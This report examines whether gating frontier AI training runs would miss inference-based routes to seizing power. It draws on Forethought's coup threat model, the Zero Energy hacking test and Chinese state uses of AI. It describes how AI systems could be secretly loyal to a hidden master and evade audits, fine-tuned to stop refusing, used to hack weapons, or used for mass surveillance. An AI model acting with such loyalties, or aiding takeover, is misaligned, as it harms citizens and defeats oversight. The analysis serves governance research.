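# Whether gating frontier AI training runs misses the uses of AI that matter most for seizing power

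## What would a gate on frontier training runs control, and what would it leave alone?

A training gate is a rule that the largest computations used to produce new AI models may start only after several independent parties approve them. One reason for such a rule is that a president, general or chief executive who alone commanded an AI system far ahead of everyone else's might use it to take over a state. If building such a system required the consent of several others, no one person could build it in secret or on their own authority. Other people want the same rule, or a stricter one, because they fear that the AI system itself would escape human control. The gate controls only training, and most of the debate about it concerns what happens to a model afterwards.

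### From training to use

Compute means the computing work that goes into building and running AI models, or the hardware that does the work. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has covered and FLOP/s to its speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and 10^25 is a tenth of that.

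A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. A training run is the long computation that sets them. Chips pass large amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights so that its predictions improve. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce a model that matches or exceeds the best existing one. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, a short round of further training that changes the model's behaviour, for instance on examples of one task. Fine-tuning typically takes far less compute than the original run.

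Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. One request takes very little compute compared with training, but a widely used model handles so many requests that their total can exceed the training compute by several factors of ten. Because the weights are a file, a developer can load the same model onto many sets of chips at once, and each set can handle many tasks at the same time. Each instance working on its own task is called a copy. Developers run copies for outside customers (external inference) and for their own purposes, such as writing their own software (internal inference). Some developers also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it.

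### A start switch with several keys

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve mechanisms by which governments and others could act on AI through its hardware, including multiparty control of the largest computations. The paper presents multiparty control as a speculative idea that only extreme scenarios might justify, and notes that its nineteen authors disagreed about which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

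At present, whoever owns or rents the chips decides what they compute. Under multi-party authorization, the chips, or the software that drives them, would start a large job only after checking that every required party had signed it cryptographically. The developer would describe the planned run to each of these keyholders, who would judge the risk and then sign or refuse. A multisignature protocol would combine their signatures into one valid authorization. Sastry and colleagues call this a system of digital "votes" and "vetoes", and suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as the keyholders. A training gate is multi-party authorization applied only to training runs above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold.

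Keyholders might abuse their vetoes. They also need information about a run to judge it, but the details of a run are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so the parties would have to agree carefully on what the developer discloses. Sastry and colleagues suggest that researchers look into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

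Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that opens only when several authorized people take part. It fits their proposal better than it fits a training gate, because it prevents unauthorized use of a finished weapon. A gate that covers only training would control the making of new models but not the use of existing ones.

Sastry and colleagues also had use in mind, and the gate was limited to training only later. Their heading names only risky training runs, but they aim for more scrutiny of "the most risky training runs and inference jobs". *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter account by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, repeats the phrase and mentions joint decisions about which systems to develop or deploy. There was good reason to include inference. In the estimates from 2021 and 2022 that Sastry and colleagues collected, inference accounted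 for 60 per cent of the energy Google spent on machine learning, while Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, put the share at 80 to 90 per cent and Amazon's cloud business put its own at 90 per cent.

The closest thing to a worked-out training gate is a draft treaty between the United States and China from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that regards superhuman AI, built by present methods, as a likely cause of human extinction. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The developer would report its code, its data and its estimate of the FLOP, and the treaty's technical body could pause the run midway. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned, except for specialized runs that the technical body had authorized. Requiring approval from both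 governments' inspectors would help guard against a would-be autocrat, who might control one group of inspectors but would be unlikely to control both. But MIRI's team conceded in the treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that nobody could feasibly stop people from using existing models with published weights, so the treaty would only ban large further training of them.

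### Why training became the thing to count

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that a regulator would ideally act on what a model can do, but that nobody knows this until the model exists, when it may be too late to contain it. Compute is easier to regulate. A developer has to budget for it, so an inspector can ask for the figure before training and check it against the chips afterwards.

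Compute is also a fair predictor of ability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and weights, a pattern known as scaling laws. Ability at particular tasks improves less smoothly. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 x 10^22 FLOP. The broad relationship has held even as developers let models work longer on each question, at inference. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared benchmark scores and found that models with more training compute did better at any given amount of inference.

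Frontier training runs are also few and large. MIRI cites an estimate that only about 30 models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train as of 2025. Frontier runs already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023. They last weeks or months and need thousands of chips in constant, fast communication, which usually means a large data centre. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A handful of companies control the chip supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies TSMC's most advanced machines. Inspectors can count chips, and chips could carry built-in usage counters. A high threshold also leaves universities and small firms alone, which matters a good deal to legislators.

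Inference has fewer of these advantages. Sastry and colleagues thought compute was informative about inference too, since a model's impact tends to grow with how widely it is run, but they noted that some individual uses matter far more than others.

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance on less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took, so a gate at frontier scale would not cover a dangerous specialist model of that size. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, by about threefold a year according to an estimate that MIRI uses, and MIRI's team suspects the true rate is faster. At the threefold rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and a fixed gate would no longer cover it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier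 also warn, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, that unclear rules about what compute to count leave loopholes.

### The thresholds in law and in proposals

Governments have adopted compute thresholds, but none has attached a multi-party gate to one.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | What happens above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk", which brings extra duties | In force |
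| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer notifies the government and shares safety test results | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer publishes a safety framework and reports critical incidents | In force |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP, then 10^24 | Monitoring and two-country approval, then a ban | Proposal |

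The EU AI Act's *Article 51* classes some general-purpose models as carrying systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These rules have applied since August 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, to which the Commission had not committed.

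SB 53, which California's governor signed on 29 September 2025, counts the computing power used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law requires companies to disclose information and has the state do some checking, an approach GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls "trust but verify". New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Moses (2026) noted in November, in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, that California sets no standard a frontier model must meet before release. The National Law Review reports that SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so a takeover without casualties or property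 damage would not clearly qualify.

Most treaty proposals set lower compute thresholds and restrict more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, lists thresholds of 10^21 FLOP from Miotti and Wasil, 10^23 from Bilge, 10^24 from Trager and others, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. MIRI says the thresholds vary ten-thousandfold because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

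The thresholds now in force trigger duties only for the developer, and the stricter proposals would add bans. A company in Brussels or San Francisco that completes the required paperwork can begin a training run without outside approval.

### What a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

Suppose a developer spreads 10^26 FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips must then sustain about 1.2 x 10^19 FLOP/s. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to do 10^24 FLOP, or about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. The run therefore needs about 11,600 H100s at full speed, or twice that if they average half speed. The H100 dates from 2022, and a chip three times as fast would reduce the number to below 3,900.

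At MIRI's rough 2025 price of $500,000 for 16, the H100s alone would cost about $360 million. They would draw about 15 megawatts before cooling, and a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to do the same job. Nobody does a run like this by accident, and few could do it unnoticed, but a rule can still fail to cover part of it. The revoked American order required developers to report large runs, and it required owners to report clusters only above 10^20 operations per second, more than eight times the speed in this example. A developer willing to train this slowly would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

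After a training run ends, the owner of the chips can use them to run the finished model around the clock, for any purpose, and no compute threshold applies to that use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, American and British regimes and found that none of them covers inference.

The objection to gating training alone is that a person or faction set on seizing power may not need the next model. If the best existing one is capable enough, they can run thousands of copies of it, let it work longer on each problem and fine-tune away its refusals. Or they can start from a model whose weights are already public. None of this would require a keyholder's signature.

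## Which routes to seizing power need a new frontier training run?

How much it matters that a training gate misses some uses of AI depends on which uses would help someone take over a state. A use matters most if it greatly raises the actor's chance of success and the actor could not easily get the same help another way. An AI army that never refuses an order meets both conditions, while a chatbot that drafts a strongman's speeches meets neither, because speechwriters are easy to hire and speeches seldom decide a coup.

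Most coups depend on other people's cooperation, or at least their silence. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers do not want to fight their own side, so each tries to end up with the winner. The plotters therefore need to convince everyone that they have already won. They take the radio station, announce that the senior generals are with them and occupy a few important buildings, and when nobody objects, the claim starts to look true. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army can be enough, because the rest have no safe way to ask one another what they think. Dependence on others can also undo a coup. In Ghana, he says, a military government faced so much discontent that it handed power back.

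On this account, AI could give a plotter better strategy than the opposition has and a way to manage without human helpers. The second is much harder to get elsewhere, because rulers have always been able to hire clever advisers but have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to cooperate.

### Forethought's threat model

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of how this might happen. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officials, and they name three risk factors.

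One route to seizing power is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders, and the robots' makers might never decide what the robots should do when an order is illegal. This loyalty would be open and may even be lawful.

Another route is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the army or ministry that bought it but works for somebody else. Forethought worries most about company executives doing this. An executive whose engineers were mostly AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation could do the same to its successors, and some of them could eventually control weapons.

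The last is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. If everyone had AI that was very good at strategy and hacking, rivals could hold each other in check, but Forethought expects access to narrow as fewer companies can afford to compete and those companies keep their most dangerous models to themselves. Forethought notes in an appendix that even when everyone can use a model, a few people could hold most of the inference compute needed to get the best out of it, and senior figures in a company can steer compute to their own projects.

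### Four ways to take control of an army

Forethought describes four military routes, and three of them work only if the state has already deployed fully autonomous weapons. The whole army does not need to be automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

With a *flawed command structure*, the army's AI systems answer to one person, who orders them to stage a coup. This depends on whom the systems have learned to obey, which developers mostly determine in fine-tuning. Operating the systems then takes inference, but a force the size of a few battalions would use very little compared with a commercial AI service. The hard part is political, because somebody has to persuade or pressure the army into buying weapons that obey one person, and that doesn't require a large computation.

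If the same weapons had *secret loyalties*, they would serve someone outside the chain of command. Davidson said on AXRP that 10 per cent of them would be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. According to Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026), an outsider can attempt to tamper with the main training data, but without much control over the result. Tampering with the fine-tuning data usually takes an insider but may be likelier to work. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes an experiment of this second kind, in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned existing Qwen-2.5 models to favour a particular party under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic access could not tell these models from normal ones. Asking the models outright never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what they were looking for.

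That experiment required no frontier run, but it produced only narrow loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats as an open question whether anyone can yet build a model that looks for chances to help its hidden master in every situation. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence for this. A coup would probably need something closer to that broad loyalty, because a weapon with a narrow loyalty does only what its makers foresaw.

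*Hacking* is the route for an actor who controls none of the weapons. If one supplier produced most of them in a hurry, they might share the same flaws, and an attacker with far better AI could disable some and commandeer others. Such an attack would take a great deal of inference, because many copies of a model would have to search many systems at once. Whether it also takes a new training run depends on what AI the defenders can use. In Forethought's scenario, a president and a few officials use hacking tools that nobody else is allowed to have, so the model already exists and the plotters' advantage comes from the restriction.

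The fourth route, a *rapid, secret build-out* of military force, doesn't require weapons already in service. A company or head of state would use AI to invent new weapons and robots to make them, with no human workforce to raise the alarm. Forethought imagines one project doing more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. This would require inference on the largest scale, as well as factories. In Forethought's illustration, the company first automates its own AI development and pulls far ahead of everyone else, which would very likely involve more frontier runs.

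### Taking control without an army of robots

Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all without AI. Mature democracies almost never suffer coups but are more vulnerable to backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power one at a time. Davidson gives Venezuela as a complete example and Hungary as a recent partial one.

AI could speed this up in ordinary-looking ways. Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. A leader with cheap AI labour could use all of these powers, and could choose to use them against opponents. AI systems could also replace officials who stall, including those in bodies such as electoral commissions that exist to restrain the leader. They could help with campaign strategy, targeted disinformation and finding legal loopholes. All of these uses are inference on a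 capable general model, perhaps with some fine-tuning to stop it refusing. Replacing officials also requires installing AI in the ministries.

Forethought also describes a conventional military scenario that closely fits Singh's theory. Most officers have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A small group of officers hacks it and uses it to tell all the others at once that the army supports the coup and the matter is settled. The hacked system serves the same purpose as the captured radio station. This scenario requires only a widely used AI adviser and a way to tamper with it, not autonomous weapons.

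*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds slower routes. A company with a lasting monopoly on the best AI might grow so rich that it could ignore governments, or AI advisers might skew everyone's beliefs to favour the companies that built the AI. The first route probably involves repeated frontier runs, because the company has to stay ahead. The second depends on how a developer trains and instructs a model that millions of people already use.

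### The routes and their computations

Forethought describes its routes in enough detail to sort them by computation, though it does not do so. The last column below assumes someone has already trained a model good enough for each route.

| Route | What must already be in place | Computation used in the attempt | Another frontier run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Autonomous weapons in part of the army | Fine-tuning, then modest inference | No |
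| Secret loyalties in weapons | Autonomous weapons from a compromised supplier | Tampering during the main run, or fine-tuning after it | No for narrow loyalties; unknown for broad ones |
| Hacking weapons | Autonomous weapons with shared flaws | Mass inference | Only if the defenders have equally good AI |
| Secret build-out | Factories and robots, or the means to build them | Mass inference | Probably, to get far enough ahead |
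| Coup through a shared AI adviser | Officers who rely on one system | Inference for hacking, or fine-tuning | No |
| Backsliding | An elected leader; AI in ministries helps | Inference, some fine-tuning | No |
| Economic dominance | A near monopoly on the best AI | Mass inference over years | Probably |

New frontier training runs are probably needed only for routes in which one project gets far ahead of all others, and gating runs would help most there. The other routes are limited by something other than training compute, such as a compliant army or control of a ministry.

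The last column, though, depends heavily on the supposition that an existing model is good enough. If none is, every route in the table begins with a frontier run, and keyholders who refused that run would block them all.

### Approval comes before misuse

Keyholders who approved the 100-day run in the previous section's example would sign before the first day. They could look at the code, the data and the developer's stated purpose, but they could not know who would be president in three years, which ministry would buy the model or who would be running the company by then.

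The developer may be honest at this stage. Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Such a person would have no plot for the keyholders to discover when they sign, because the temptation comes later, from the finished model.

Keyholders also can't approve the good uses and refuse the bad ones, because both come from the same weights. An engineer has to find a security flaw before patching it, and an attacker starts the same way. Much of what helps a would-be autocrat, such as lobbying, is legal when anybody else does it. Forethought points out that some misuse might be visible only across many sessions, so no single request would look wrong to somebody reading it. Keyholders, who decide months earlier from a description of a training run, have far less information.

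Approving a well-behaved model also does not ensure that it stays well behaved. Companies' technical staff often fine-tune models for research, and Forethought warns that any such fine-tuning could produce a version that breaks the rules the original follows.

Secret loyalty is a partial exception, because some of the harm could happen during the approved run. Forethought argues that the time to prevent it may be long before an army starts buying AI, since a compromised system could try hard to pass the army's tests. A gate would therefore involve outsiders at roughly the right time, but they might not notice anything wrong. Checking only the FLOP total would not reveal a secret loyalty, and even a close inspection of code and data might miss tampering that came afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne think that companies probably vet the later training data less strictly than the data for the main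 run.

### How close are the models of late 2026?

In April 2025, Forethought wrote that AI would need capabilities "far beyond those we see today" before it notably raised the risk of coups. Every route in the table still required at least one more frontier training run at that point, so a gate adopted then would have covered them all.

Hacking has advanced the most since then. In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of its skill at exploiting software, the kind of restriction Forethought had predicted for advanced hacking. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The test was easier than attacking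 a guarded military system because it had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the attack used only inference on finished models.

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. Supervision matters more here than the percentage, because Forethought's secret-loyalty scenario requires an executive to direct AI researchers with hardly anyone watching.

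AI is less capable at physical work. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reports that the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which is far from what replacing an infantryman would require. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) found no AI breakthrough, as of late 2025, that threatened American military superiority.

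The evidence on persuasion is thin. The same paper cites a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 per cent of the time, much more often than people did. Changing individual opinions still falls short of winning an election, and Forethought itself says it is unclear how much better than humans AI will become at political strategy.

Governments already use a good deal of AI. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting in operations. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 per cent of American federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These systems mostly advise people rather than replace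 them. That is enough for the shared-adviser scenario if most officers trust the same adviser, but the autonomous-weapons routes require far more.

The models of late 2026 partly meet Forethought's assumption, which requires AI that beats top experts for a given amount of compute. A model that matched them only at enormous expense would fall short. Backsliding and the shared adviser could plausibly proceed with existing models. The build-out and the robot-soldier routes probably still need better AI, and a gate adopted today could block the training runs that produce it.

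### What critics of the threat model answer

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) accepts that AI could concentrate power even when it works exactly as its operators intend, but argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. A convincing pathway also has to explain why the available means of correction fail. Forethought's explanation for the military routes is that machines replace the soldiers who could refuse orders and the workers who could strike. Its explanation for backsliding is weaker, because courts, newspapers and opposition parties would still exist for much of the process and would be using similar models unless the leader had better AI or much more compute. AI's contribution is therefore easiest to doubt in the route that needs the least computation. But backsliding already happens without AI, so a modest contribution from AI might be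 enough.

The 80,000 Hours profile lists other objections. AI might reach a low ceiling in skills such as persuasion. Automated AI research might bring only a small speed-up, in which case no developer would get far ahead. Competition might put good models in everyone's hands, and people who already hold power will fight to keep it. A plotter might hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on their owner. Hadshar, who wrote the profile and co-wrote the Forethought report, supports the threat model but takes these objections seriously. The profile concludes only that extreme concentration is far from certain, but likely enough to worry about.

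If automated research brings only a small speed-up, the build-out and economic dominance become much less likely, and those are the routes a training gate can control most effectively. The likelihood of backsliding would fall much less, because a leader who already controls the police and the tax office does not need to be years ahead of anyone in AI.

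## What could someone do by running many copies of an existing model?

What a leader who wants to erode democracy could do with a finished model depends on how many copies they can run at once and what each copy can do. Arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the number of copies. Evidence of what each copy can do comes from a British hacking test from December 2026 and a growing record of governments using AI on their own citizens.

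### Counting the copies

Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. To process one token, the chips multiply each weight by a number and add the result to a running total, which makes about two FLOP per weight. Many recent models use only part of their weights for any given token, so only these active weights, usually called active parameters, count. The number of copies that a set of chips can run is then:

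copies = available FLOP/s ÷ (FLOP per token x tokens per second per copy)

The 11,600 H100s in the earlier example do 10^26 FLOP in 100 days by sustaining about 1.2 x 10^19 FLOP/s. If the finished model has 100 billion active parameters, each token takes 2 x 10^11 FLOP. A copy writing 50 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read, would then use 10^13 FLOP/s. At that rate, one chip can run 100 copies, and the whole fleet about 1.2 million. Forethought multiplies the number of copies by five because they also run on nights and weekends. On that basis, the fleet would put in as many hours as six million employees, more than twice the civilian workforce of the American federal government.

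The real number would be lower, mainly because of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them holds 640. The weights take up at least 100 of these, and under the formula 800 copies would share the rest. Each copy would have about 0.7 gigabytes to store intermediate results about the text it is processing. If these take 100 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure for a model of this size, each copy can handle some 7,000 tokens at a time, or about 5,000 words. That is plenty for drafting a letter but far too little for working through a police file. If each copy handled ten times as much text, the fleet could run only about 120,000 copies.

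Chips also sit idle when too few requests arrive to fill them, or when copies are waiting for a web page to load or a program to finish. If the chips did useful work only 30 per cent of the time, the ideal 1.2 million would fall to about 350,000, even with unlimited memory.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. The formula gives a figure a few times lower, so a fleet a few times larger or a model a few times smaller would reach millions. Ord adds that if developers used 100 times more compute on each task, the same chips would run only a hundredth as many copies.

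Forethought's figure of 1 to 10 billion copies for a single AI project by 2030 assumes much more hardware than anyone used for a 10^26 run, and AI that needs no more FLOP than a human brain to do the same thinking. At 10^13 FLOP/s per copy, a billion copies would need 10 million H100s, more than 800 times the fleet in the example. They would draw about 13 gigawatts before cooling, the output of about 13 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more work per watt, but the billions are still a forecast for 2030, whereas anyone who owns a frontier training cluster could run hundreds of thousands of copies today.

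### What one copy can do to a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the hacking test mentioned earlier, a simulated company network named Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Each model started with a computer connected to the network and no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the models to find.

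GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a true success rate of only 78 per cent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, but models have improved quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended AISI network, and it succeeded in only 3 of its 10 attempts.

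Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that several conditions favoured the models. The network had automated protection on its machines but no active defenders. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error in a router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on. However, AISI thought that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve the results.

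AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses that the tests ran with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what the public can do with the models. This is less reassuring about coups than about ordinary crime, because a company executive or head of state with access to an unrestricted version would face no safeguards.

The test can also be used to check the estimated number of copies. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which over 15.4 hours is about 1,300 a second, or 26 times the rate assumed above. Most of these tokens were presumably text that the model reread at each step, and servers can reuse some of their earlier calculations for that. If they reused none, and if the model had 100 billion active parameters (OpenAI does not publish the number), the example fleet could run about 44,000 such attacks at once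 instead of 1.2 million copies.

An attacker could still make many attempts. On the same assumptions, one run takes about 1.5 x 10^19 FLOP, which the whole fleet could do in a little over a second. An attacker would need nearly seven million runs to use 10^26 FLOP. At $168 per run, attempts on 10,000 networks would cost about $1.7 million. Defenders would be watching most of those networks, and nobody has published how often the models would succeed on defended networks.

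### Reading everybody's messages

Screening a population for dissent takes less skill than hacking and involves far more text. If a government had a model read 5,000 tokens (about 3,750 words) a day for each of 50 million people, the model would process 250 billion tokens a day. A fairly small model with 10 billion active parameters needs 2 x 10^10 FLOP per token, so the daily total would be 5 x 10^21 FLOP, or 5.8 x 10^16 FLOP/s around the clock. With chips that each do 10^15 FLOP/s, this would take 58 chips at full speed, or about 190 at 30 per cent use. At this rate, it would take about 55 years to use 10^26 FLOP.

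At the price MIRI assumes, 190 H100s would cost about $6 million. They would draw roughly a quarter of a megawatt before cooling. Buying the service at commercial rates would cost far more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the AISI test works out to about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate the screening would cost $575,000 a day, or $210 million a year, which is about $4 per person. A government running a small model itself should pay much less, because that rate is for one of the best models in the world and includes OpenAI's profit.

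A larger model or a larger country changes the numbers a good deal. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The table is still based on 5,000 tokens a day and 30 per cent use.

| People screened | Active parameters | FLOP a day | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
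| 50 million | 10 billion | 5 x 10^21 | 190 | 55 years |
| 50 million | 37 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.9 x 10^22 | 710 | 15 years |
| 1.4 billion (China) | 10 billion | 1.4 x 10^23 | 5,400 | 2 years |
| 1.4 billion (China) | 37 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 5.2 x 10^23 | 20,000 | 6 months |

The smaller deployments need so little computing power because the model reads thousands of tokens but writes only a short verdict, and chips process input faster than they generate output.

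Mistakes are a bigger obstacle than compute. A model that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day would flag 50,000 innocent people to the police daily. The government could recheck those 50,000 using a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 100,000 tokens per person, this would add only 10^21 FLOP a day, a fifth of the first pass. Officers would have to handle anyone still flagged. The calculation also assumes that the government already has the messages. To get them, it would have to tap networks or force companies to cooperate, and more inference would not do either.

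### What governments already do with existing models

Most of the documented cases are in China. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. It describes a February 2025 announcement by the city of Hangzhou that DeepSeek-R1 was helping to process data in its City Brain, which pools information from sensors and cameras across the city. Many local police forces made similar announcements that year. One county force in Gansu province described a DeepSeek platform that analyses suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. The prison administration in Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to build profiles of prisoners from their communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments.

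Courts and prosecutors also use AI. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, 28 of them courts, were using Spark, a language model from the Chinese company iFlyTek. In March 2025, Shanghai's prosecutors added DeepSeek to their case-handling system, which recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the model recommends prison has to explain why on an approval form that goes to a superior, which makes leniency more trouble than severity. Forethought worries about AI replacing officials who might refuse. In Shanghai, the official keeps the job but has less room to refuse.

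AI now does much of the work of online censorship. Baidu, the Chinese search company, sells other businesses a service built on its Ernie models that screens text, images and video. Ryan and colleagues concluded from more than 100 job advertisements for censors that human reviewers still handle satire, coded speech and shifting political sensitivities. Existing models are also poor at Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, for which there is little commercial demand, so the Chinese state is paying for new models that can monitor them. Such specialist models probably need far less training compute than any frontier run.

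Some of ASPI's evidence comes from officials and vendors who have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do. Ryan and colleagues themselves judge that generative AI in the City Brains is at a fairly early stage, and that AI in the courts worsens existing dangers but does not create new kinds.

The most detailed account of state propaganda is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes one ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked for help planning a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

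Other reports that the user pasted in described "cyber special operations" against critics of the government, with 300 operators in one province, thousands of accounts and similar teams elsewhere. The user claimed that teams in the province had tried out DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8 on their own machines. Qwen2.5 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with open-weight versions ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. YOLOv8 recognizes objects in images, and even its largest version has under 70 million parameters. OpenAI could not confirm the claim, and the user did not say which versions the teams had tried. All three models were publicly available, and using them would not have required a new frontier training run.

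The propaganda itself mostly failed. The user reported that one unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 of which drew more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI found that some videos from the campaign against Takaichi had single-digit views. It concluded that, across the operations in its report, the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Intimidation may have worked better, since the user's reports mention critics who lost followers, posted less or gave up.

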